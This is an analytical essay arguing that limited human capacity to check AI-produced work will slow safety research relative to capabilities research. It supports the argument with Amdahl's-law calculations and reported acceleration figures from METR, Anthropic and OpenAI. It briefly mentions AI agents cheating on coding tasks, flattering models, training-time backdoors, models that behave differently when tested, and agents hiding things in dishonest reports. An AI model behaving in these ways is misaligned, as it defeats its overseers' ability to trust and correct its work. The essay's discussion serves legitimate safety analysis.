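# Human Checking Capacity as a Limit on AI Safety Research during AI-Accelerated Development

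## The claim and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to show that they do. Its largest part, alignment research, deals with the goals and habits that systems learn in training. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Until recently, people did nearly all the work in both fields. AI systems now do a growing share, but people still decide which results to believe. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), oversight of AI systems today "bottoms out in human judgement". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.

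The claim is that this dependence on human judgement will slow safety research relative to capabilities research during a period of AI-accelerated development. As AI systems take over more of the work, a laboratory can produce far more code, experiments and arguments. But a safety result is of little use until someone qualified has checked it, and the number of qualified people grows slowly. Human verification bandwidth, the amount of AI-produced work that qualified people can check properly in a given time, therefore sets the pace of safety research, while capabilities research relies on tests and scores and moves faster. If that is right, the safety tools available for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) will be less mature, relative to the system, than those available for the first transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and the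 pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution).

### Three premises

The argument depends on three premises, any of which could be false while the others are true: AI labour multiplies research output, people must still check safety results, and their capacity to do so grows slowly.

Optimists and pessimists about automated safety research mostly agree that AI labour multiplies research output. That alone doesn't favour capabilities research over safety research. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that a shortage of talent mostly held back alignment research. Automation would ease the shortage, and a developer could then move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever its alignment techniques fell short.

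The claim that people must check safety results needs more defence. One reason is that errors in safety research can do more harm than errors in capabilities research, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). A mistake in capabilities research wastes a training run, and the researchers try again. A mistake in a safety case (a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) may allow an irreversible catastrophe. Leike argued that alignment research also needs closer scrutiny than other work because it shapes how developers build the next system, which offers a misaligned AI a route to power over people. Finally, in a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI counted convincing the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments as part of solving the problem. By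 that standard, a proof of safety that only an AI could follow would not be enough.

People need not approve every step, however. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which AI research continues without pause while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. Slow checking then limits how far anyone should trust the results, but it doesn't delay them. Carlsmith distinguishes this arrangement from handover, the point at which people stop checking research results themselves and rely on AI systems they have judged trustworthy. A sound handover would make the premise that people must check the results false, so human checking capacity would no longer limit safety research.

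Checking capacity grows slowly because a good reviewer of alignment work takes years to train, and the field started small. An early essay on the subject, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, put the number of alignment researchers in the world at about 300, with about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. Those figures are old, but no hiring programme can match the speed at which a developer starts more copies of an AI agent. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) presents a formal model in which human verification capacity is fixed in the short run and the share of work that people check falls as AI output grows. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and the rising price of expertise raise the cost of verifying it. Competitive pressure then leads firms to deploy unverified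 work. Safety research could therefore appear to keep its pace despite a shortage of checkers, while producing results that nobody has good grounds to rely on.

### Why capabilities research might escape the limit

Those premises imply that human checking capacity limits safety research. Capabilities results need checking too, so this limit favors capabilities research only if that work is easier to check. Carlsmith thinks much of it is.

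He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work, including much capabilities research, is judged by a number that either improves or does not, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Other work resembles biology or physics, where researchers run experiments, propose explanations and test their predictions, and people have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. Much alignment research is of this kind, including the experiments in which researchers trained a model on insecure code and watched it misbehave in unrelated settings. In what he calls conceptual research, evaluators can only think and argue, as philosophers do. Threat models, overall strategies and safety cases fall largely into this group, and people have a weak record of reaching agreement on such matters. A commenter on the forum copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* drew a sharper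 contrast, arguing that capabilities progress is ultimately judged by objective measures such as revenue, or later the world's output of chips and electricity, whereas alignment is judged only by people, who may be wrong.

The contrast between safety and capabilities research is weaker for experimental work. AI agents already cheat on the kinds of coding tasks involved in capabilities research, and a flattering model could persuade a lab to adopt a bad plan. Evaluation failures therefore slow capabilities research too, which gives companies a commercial motive to fix them. Alignment experimenters also have advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and alter the inside of the systems they study and work at computer speed. Their experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments do. On this evidence, the claim is much stronger for conceptual safety work than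 for empirical safety work, so its importance depends heavily on how much conceptual work AI safety requires.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts without major untestable conceptual advances. He assumes that they will need many more such advances to reach safe superintelligence. The work that is hardest to check would therefore fall mostly between these two milestones.

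### Relative maturity

Relative maturity is how well developed and tested safety tools are compared with the capability of the system they are applied to. It can fall even as the tools improve. Suppose researchers can reliably catch a model that conceals mistakes in work an expert could redo in a day. A year later, their method may be twice as good and still be less adequate if the model now carries out projects that would take a team of experts several years and that no one can redo.

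In his talk on the subject, Carlsmith distinguished a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built, from its safety range, the level of capability it knows how to make safe. He described the alignment problem as keeping the frontier within the range all the way to superintelligence. Whether the range keeps up depends on how fast safety research moves relative to capabilities research along the way.

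People will have built the safety tools for the first transformative AI largely at human speed, over years in which models grew gradually and experts could follow most of what the models did. The tools for superintelligence would come from a shorter and far busier period, in which AI systems do most of the research and the next system may arrive before anyone has understood the findings about the last one. The claim is only that the ratio gets worse, not that the tools for the first transformative AI are good in absolute terms.

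Some forecasters expect the opposite. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, describes a "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, in which alignment research becomes more productive as AI becomes more capable, so its productivity rises along with the risks. On that view, most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, and relative maturity need not fall. The paper responds that a lack of institutional capacity, not of intelligence, is the main thing holding back automated alignment research. Checking capacity is narrower than institutional capacity, but both objections imply that more capable AI is not enough for safety research to keep pace.

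### From a talent shortage to a checking shortage

Much of this debate concerns a plan Leike proposed in March 2022 to build a "minimal viable product for alignment", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel. The field then had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and Leike wanted a way to turn computing power, and so money, into alignment progress. He said the plan's main weakness was that a very similar system might accelerate AI progress faster than alignment progress. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a forum post, criticizes the plan on similar grounds, citing an argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that some necessary parts of alignment research may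 be very hard to speed up in calendar time, however much the rest accelerates.

OpenAI took up the plan in July 2023 with its Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and gave itself four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. To train AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, the team would use other AI systems to help evaluate them, an approach known as scalable oversight.

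The plan changed the role of human researchers. Leike had written that if AI systems generate most alignment work, people can concentrate on evaluating it. That relieves the shortage of people who can produce research but leaves a shortage of people who can judge it, so the less human effort judging takes, the more the plan helps.

Carlsmith gave his talk in April 2025 at Anthropic, another leading AI developer, and published the essay as part of a series on solving the alignment problem. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capabilities research; in the other, safe access to more capable AI improves people's ability to handle the next system. If the capabilities loop takes off while safety work "remains bottlenecked on slow, scarce humans", he expects disaster, unless the problem turns out to need little labour or developers hold back. He therefore argues for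 automating alignment research, which he thinks has a real chance of working. He reasons that building an expert-level AI alignment researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could build the researcher instead and then have its help. But he worries that people who cannot tell good alignment research from bad will struggle to train an AI to do it or to know when to believe it, which would leave safety work limited by human speed again.

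### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike's optimism is based on the general principle that evaluating work takes much less effort than producing it. He repeated this principle in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and applied it to alignment research. His most telling example comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review, yet committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

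The figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 62% of the time, and reviewers who agree can share a mistake. Leike said that his examples did not establish the principle for alignment research, and that work designed to deceive may be far harder to check. For instance, someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible will miss it.

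John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 post against the principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one. His example is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. In his view, checking seems easy because people think of problems whose answers are easy to check, such as equations, where one can substitute the solution back in.

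One reply in the discussion below the post was that a customer can reject a doubtful program and ask for one that plainly halts. Similarly, security flaws in software are hard to find but usually quick to confirm once someone points them out, and AI systems could do that. Another commenter objected that reviewers look competent only because nobody requires them to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would take the job if missing an error meant death. The response was that delegation works as long as cheating has a meaningful chance of being discovered. The remaining disagreement is about how many missed errors are tolerable. Most delegated work can tolerate quite a few, but the stricter standard seems right for a safety argument about a system that could do irreversible harm, at least for the few results on which the whole argument depends.

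In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, he argued, delegation is viable in some deep and general way. A commenter on Leike's March 2022 proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, had raised a related problem, that a process searching for alignment strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer.

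Even if Leike is right about the effort, human checking would still eventually limit the research. If reviewing takes 12 hours and writing takes 1,000, one full-time reviewer can keep up with about 80 full-time writers, but a developer with enough computing power can run many more agents than that.

### Time, expertise and judgement

"Checking capacity" covers reading time, expertise and sound judgement. Reading time runs short when more work arrives than qualified people have hours to read. Expertise runs short when someone has the hours but cannot follow the work. Hiring an expert may not solve this because, as *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues, recognising an expert already takes some expertise. Judgement fails when a competent person reads carefully and still reaches the wrong conclusion. Hiring helps with reading time, and training helps with expertise after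 some years. Neither helps much with judgement on questions where the experts themselves disagree, which is the situation that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes for parts of alignment research.

An older survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), drew part of this distinction. It defines scalable oversight as effective supervision with "limited resources and bandwidth". It classes mistakes caused by too little time, attention or care as tractable, and treats the difficulty of overseeing systems that may outperform people as a separate problem. These categories overlap, though. A reviewer who has the complete record of an experiment but time to read only a tenth of it is in much the same position as one who received only a tenth. Some workers paid to give human feedback also now pass the job to chatbots,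 which removes the human judgement from the feedback.

The most systematic list comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with context. Their values differ and often conflict. Their attention and throughput are limited. Their counterfactual reasoning, the ability to work out what would happen under other conditions, is also limited. They cannot verify work beyond their own expertise. The list covers training, auditing and overseeing AI systems in general, but it also applies well to checking research, which is one part of that work. Throughput corresponds to reading time and verification to expertise. The other three bottlenecks concern judgement, and adding staff would not remove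 them.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, gives examples of biased judgement. An irrelevant third option shifts people's preference between two others, a number they have just seen pulls their estimates towards it, and they tend to stop searching once they find something good enough. A reviewer choosing among several AI-written explanations of one experiment is exposed to all three effects. Contested values matter less for judging a technical finding than for deciding how much risk is acceptable. People's limited ability to reason about counterfactuals directly affects safety cases, which depend on predicting what a model would do in untested circumstances.

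More reading time would still help judgement a little. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* notes that people make more errors of judgement under time pressure, and that training then builds those errors into the AI system.

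## What a fixed amount of checking does to the pace of research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. People spend 80 of them writing code, running experiments and drafting, and 20 checking whether the result holds. If AI does the 80 hours of work ten times faster and the checking takes as long as before, the project takes 28 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even with an infinitely fast AI it would take 20 hours, so speeding up the AI alone could not make the project go more than five times faster.

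### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl made the argument about parallel computing in 1967. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, so the remaining part eventually sets the pace. For research, let f be the share of the work that consists of human checking, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. Each hour of work at the old pace becomes (1 − f)/s hours of accelerated work plus f hours of checking, so the overall speed-up is

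1 / ((1 − f)/s + f)

As s grows, (1 − f)/s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up climbs towards 1/f without ever exceeding it.

Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people do with AI agents. In one example, 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of new insights, each depending on the one before, so science can speed up at most tenfold. Liang considers this consistent with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years, though a tenfold speedup would only reach the ten-year end of that range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites Amdahl's law and reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck in the company's own work.

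### Safety and capabilities research compared

To apply the formula to both kinds of research, we can assume for illustration that checking takes 20% of the work in safety research and 2% in capabilities research. The gap reflects the argument that capabilities researchers can rely on scores. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, adds that a capable model can often detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, so even a good score on a safety test needs interpretation.

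If AI makes everything except checking ten times faster, safety research goes 3.6 times faster and capabilities research 8.5 times faster. If it makes everything except checking a hundred times faster, safety research goes 4.8 times faster and capabilities research 33.6 times faster. Moving from the tenfold to the hundredfold speedup therefore nearly quadruples the pace of capabilities research but raises the pace of safety research by only about a third.

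Dividing the safety speed-up by the capabilities speed-up gives a rough measure of the two fields' relative maturity. While capabilities research makes progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace, safety research makes about 4.2 years' worth at s = 10 and about 1.4 at s = 100. This takes about 14 months at s = 10 and under four months at s = 100. As s grows without limit, safety progress falls towards one year's worth for every ten of capabilities progress, which is the ratio of 2% to 20%.

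Better AI for safety researchers alone would not close the gap. Even if their AI were infinitely fast while capabilities researchers stayed at s = 10, safety research would go 5 times faster and capabilities research 8.5 times faster. The size of the gap depends heavily on how much of each field's work is assumed to be checking. Lermen writes that models cannot fake high performance on capabilities tests, but this is too strong because AI agents already cheat on coding tasks. Checking may therefore take more than 2% of capabilities work. If it takes 10%, ten years' worth of capabilities progress comes with 6.8 years' worth of safety progress at s = 10 and 5.2 at s = 100. The model also leaves out how much safety progress a more capable system needs. If the problems get harder as systems improve, even equal speed-ups would leave safety tools less adequate.

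### Waiting for computing power

Checking isn't the only step that AI may fail to speed up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model's performance, partly because someone has to train and test the model. Suppose waiting for computing power takes a further 25% of capabilities work and AI can't shorten the wait. The slow share of capabilities research is then 27%, which limits its speed-up to 3.7, compared with 5 for safety research. At s = 10, capabilities research goes 2.9 times faster and safety research 3.6 times faster. Safety research doesn't fall behind in that case, because ten years' worth of capabilities progress comes with about 12 years' worth of safety progress.

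The formula depends only on the total share of work that AI does not speed up, so whatever the value of s, safety research comes out ahead once waiting for computing power takes more than 18% of capabilities work, the difference between 20% and 2%. If safety researchers wait too, the share of work spent waiting must be more than 18 percentage points higher in capabilities research than in safety research. For example, if waiting takes 10% of safety research and 25% of capabilities research, the shares that AI does not speed up are 30% and 27%, and safety research falls slightly behind again.

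Public evidence doesn't show which side of 18% the real figure lies on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power limits frontier research, and that earlier studies disagree about how severe the limit is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that the answer depends on how strongly more capable models and more computing power for experiments complement each other. If neither is much use without the other, a shortage of computing power will hold back algorithmic progress. Amdahl's law assumes the extreme case, in which a cleverer researcher can't make up for a missing hour of computing. An agent that chose its experiments better and ran fewer of them would loosen the limit.

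Developers can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more computing power. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. No one can train alignment reviewers that fast, so waiting for computing power might protect the relative maturity of safety tools for a while, but the wait might then shrink. However, more agents would need computing power for more experiments, so the wait might not shrink. Anthropic expects that if AI systems come to design their own successors, the supply of computing power will entirely determine the pace of AI development.

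### Ways to shorten the checking

If AI assistance also makes checking a times faster, the term f in the formula becomes f/a. Doubling the speed of checking in both fields helps safety research more, because it has more checking to speed up, but at s = 10 safety research still makes only 6 years' worth of progress while capabilities research makes 10. If only safety checking gets faster, it must become about 5.3 times faster at s = 10, and 9.2 times faster at s = 100, for safety research to match the pace of capabilities research.

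Liang simulated, on assumed costs, how far better agents reduce the human effort a task requires. With an agent that made fewer mistakes and caught 80% of its own errors, people spent less than half as much effort per decision as with a weaker one (0.36 units against 0.84). But their effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task, because the model assumes that people must settle a constant share of the decisions, those too new for the agent to predict, and inspect a constant share of its output. Automated tests for code, or mathematical proofs in a form that software can check, could remove most of the inspection. So could an agent reliable enough to check itself, although people would need long experience of its work before they could trust it. They would still have to say what they wanted on each new decision, so their effort would keep growing in proportion to the task, but at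 a lower rate. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will accelerate at different rates, depending on how well they remove the need for slow validation, with formal and theoretical fields gaining first.

Liang also mentions a counterpoint to Amdahl's law that John Gustafson made in 1988. People can use faster tools to do a bigger project in the same time, instead of finishing the same project sooner. In the 100-hour safety project, AI that is ten times faster turns the 80 hours of research into 800 hours' worth of work. Checking still takes 20 hours, so 100 hours yield 820 hours' worth. The equivalent figure for capabilities research is 982, so the gap is much smaller. This works only if a project ten times larger takes no longer to check. That may be true when researchers repeat an experiment on ten times as many models and report a single average,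 but it is not true of an argument ten times as long. Ten times as much experimental work also rarely brings ten times the progress, so 820 is a generous estimate.

Reviewers could check only a sample of the results. If they check one safety result in five, safety research goes 8.3 times faster at s = 10, almost level with capabilities research. At s = 100 it still lags, and reviewers would have to cut the sample to about one in nine for it to keep up. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but it does not show that any particular unchecked result is right. This matters when one conclusion depends on many results. Liang calculates that if each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 36.6%. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person would have to check in every 22 steps, or every 4 steps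 if each step were only 95% reliable. By the same formula, the interval grows to 223 steps at 99.9%, so more reliable agents need much less frequent checking. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one AI system may well share their mistakes. A sample would then expose a shared mistake quickly, but one that reviewers failed to recognise would affect everything the agents produced.

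Hiring more reviewers shortens the calendar time spent on checking if they can split the work. In the example, safety research would need five to nine times as many reviewers to catch up. A developer may struggle to add them smoothly because, in Liang's model of teams, everyone who works with fast agents produces more for colleagues to integrate. Under Liang's assumptions, the best team size for a fixed task falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that work ten times faster. This applies less to reviewers who check separate results, because they have little to coordinate. Their number is limited more by the supply of qualified people.

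The figures below compare the variations by how many years' worth of safety progress, at the old pace, accompany ten years' worth of capabilities progress. A figure under 10 means that safety falls behind.

| Assumption | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 20% of safety work and 2% of capabilities work | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| The same, with AI doubling the speed of checking in both | 6.0 | 1.8 |
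| The same, with reviewers checking one safety result in five | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| The same, with larger projects that take no longer to check | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| The same, with capabilities work also waiting on computing power for 25% of the time | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| The same, with waits of 10% in safety and 25% in capabilities | 9.3 | 9.0 |

### When output outruns the checkers

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers spend more of their time on checking as AI takes over the rest. In the 28-hour project, checking takes up 71% of the working time, up from 20%, and at s = 100 it takes up 96%. Many researchers could not make that switch, or would not want to. If a separate group of fixed size does the checking, verified output is the lesser of what the laboratory produces and what the group can check.

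For example, a laboratory might produce 100 safety results a year and have enough reviewers to check 150. If AI increases production modestly, verified output rises just as much, because the reviewers have time to spare. If AI multiplies production by ten, the laboratory produces 1,000 results a year and its reviewers still check 150. Verified output has grown by half, and further improvement in the AI does not increase it. The other 850 results wait in a queue, or people start relying on them unchecked.

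*Some Simple Economics of AGI* builds the same limit into a model of the whole economy, in which AI agents' work counts as productive only if people can afford to verify it. The cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the true outcome to emerge, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer sees a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good bet. This delay is especially awkward in safety research, since nobody can be sure that a technique works on a more capable system until that system exists. More experienced reviewers judge faster, but if their wages rise faster than their speed, hiring them makes each check more expensive.

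Checking capacity may even shrink. In the paper's simplified model, experts gain experience through routine work and simulated practice, and lose it over time. If agents take over half the routine work without extra practice to replace it, long-run experience falls by up to half, and the cost of each check could double. The paper calls checking only a sample of output "inevitable" at scale, and suggests limiting the number of agents based on the share of their output that goes unverified. Under that rule, if the unverified share rises from 10% to 20% and the agents are no better aligned, a developer should deploy half as many agents.

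### Does anyone need to read everything?

Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents would produce roughly 10,000 times as much text as a thousand people could read. The estimate assumes that each agent produces about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which comes to about 10¹² tokens a day for all of them. Together, a thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would cover about 10⁸ words a day, averaged over the week. Lermen projects that the ratio will reach about a million by September 2030 if the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity. The estimate also assumes that the agents have enough computing power for their experiments and that some work while others wait, so it describes a world where computing power is not the main limit.

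But people can judge research without reading everything behind it. Nobody reads a human colleague's every thought before accepting a paper, and most of the agents' text would be reasoning, failed attempts and program output. Suppose, for illustration, that each finished result takes 100 million tokens of work and that the agents report it in 10,000 words. They would finish 10,000 results a day and write 10⁸ words about them, which is as much as the thousand people can read. So the gap of four orders of magnitude disappears if people read only the reports.

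Checking a report takes more work than reading it. At Leike's estimate of 12 hours of review per conference paper, 10,000 results a day would need 120,000 hours of review, and a thousand people working 40 hours a week supply about 5,700 hours a day. The work would be about 21 times what they could do, a gap much smaller than 10,000 times but too large to close by hiring. The gap would be smaller if only a few of the results mattered, but people would still have to work out which ones.

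The full record matters more when the concern is that an agent has deliberately hidden something, since a dishonest report may look fine. Lermen proposes compressing the record by having AI systems summarise or flag the agents' activity for people to review. The reviewers then depend on those systems. Lermen also expects reviewers to check less carefully over time, because people who supervise a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few outputs turn out to be right.

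### How scarce checking changes incentives

So far, this section has assumed that the quality of the work is the same whether or not anyone checks it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of scientific publishing. The model defines verification pressure as the rate at which claims arrive, multiplied by the effort needed to check one decisively and divided by the community's capacity for such checks. At a pressure of 1 or less, reviewers can check everything. Above 1, they check a share q of the claims, equal to one divided by the pressure, and judge the rest by signals such as small benchmark gains or a polished presentation. If a conference starts at a pressure of 0.5 and its submissions rise tenfold, the pressure reaches 5 and reviewers properly check one claim in five.

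Authors respond by dividing their effort between making their work sound and making it look good. Sound work always earns a return, though each additional unit of effort earns less. Polish earns a return γ per unit, but only when nobody checks, so on average it earns (1 − q)γ. Let h′(0) be the return on the very first bit of effort that goes into soundness. Once

(1 − q)γ ≥ h′(0)

an author does best to put no effort into soundness at all. AI pushes towards this collapse in two ways, because a flood of submissions lowers q and automated writing raises γ.

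The condition does not depend on how well the conference's scores currently track quality, so a good reputation does not protect it. In the model, the correlation between scores and quality is still about 0.97 when one claim in five is checked and misleading signals vary a tenth as much as true quality.

You et al. call the collapse a mathematical inevitability if checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply and polish becomes easier, but in their model it depends on the parameters. If h′(0) is 2 and γ is 2.5, authors give up on soundness when reviewers check a fifth of the claims or fewer. If γ is 1.9 instead, they keep putting in some real effort even when nobody checks anything. If the first bit of real work is valuable enough, effort shrinks but never reaches zero. The model also has no penalty for failing a check. With a penalty, fewer checks would be enough to keep authors honest,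 and a laboratory could penalize its AI agents by retraining them or refusing to use their results.

In this model, authors are people with careers. An AI agent trained on reviewers' approval would be under similar pressure to look convincing, although from its training rather than from ambition. If so, unchecked safety results would get worse as checking became rarer, rather than keeping the usual error rate of ordinary work.

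You and colleagues propose increasing checking capacity by using AI as an adversarial auditor, for example to test whether a paper's code does what the paper claims. They oppose using AI to predict human reviewers' scores, because that produces more verdicts without more scrutiny. Such an auditor would let a fixed group of people check more work, provided that it does not make the same mistakes as the systems it audits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that when the two share blind spots, the measured share of verified work can rise while the work gets worse.

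## How much AI has sped up capabilities research

The tenfold and hundredfold speed-ups in the last section were only illustrations. The best outside estimate of the actual speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. The developers' own figures for single tasks are much larger.

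### Speed on single tasks

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

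The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Nor does it mean that research became 52 times faster. The result is useful for comparing models with each other, or a model with a person, on the same code. The task also suits AI agents unusually well, because people set the goal and the scoring method in advance and have almost nothing left to judge afterwards.

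Staff estimates cover a wider range of work. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have taken on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised similar surveys in Anthropic's February risk report. It recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

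By the autumn, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gathered these answers from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system, so they are weaker evidence than the March poll.

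Anthropic also tested whether its models can choose the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed each model only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher went wrong. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Models have become useful for spotting a colleague's wrong turn, but they are still some way from being able to direct research.

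### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

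To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. An AI system therefore rated its own maker's use of AI, which doesn't invalidate the ratings but means they need some outside checking. The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, since a modest improvement can move a lot of work from just below the AL4 threshold to just above it.

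The index shows how the human job is changing, because each task that moves from AL3 to AL4 shifts some of a person's work from directing to supervising. It doesn't measure whether the results are right or how fast the work gets done. A task that Claude leads may finish sooner, or it may wait a week for its supervisor.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar change. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

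Agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks.

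### The pace of progress as a whole

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had a large effect on the speed of its research but had not doubled it. METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety and capability report published with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The system card did not claim a sustained doubling due to AI either.

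METR's assessment is newer and more thorough. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the twofold estimate applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

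The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

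METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, while other factors probably contributed to the first jump in late 2025. If scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. So even the newest evidence doesn't clearly show that AI has doubled the pace of capabilities research, though it comes close.

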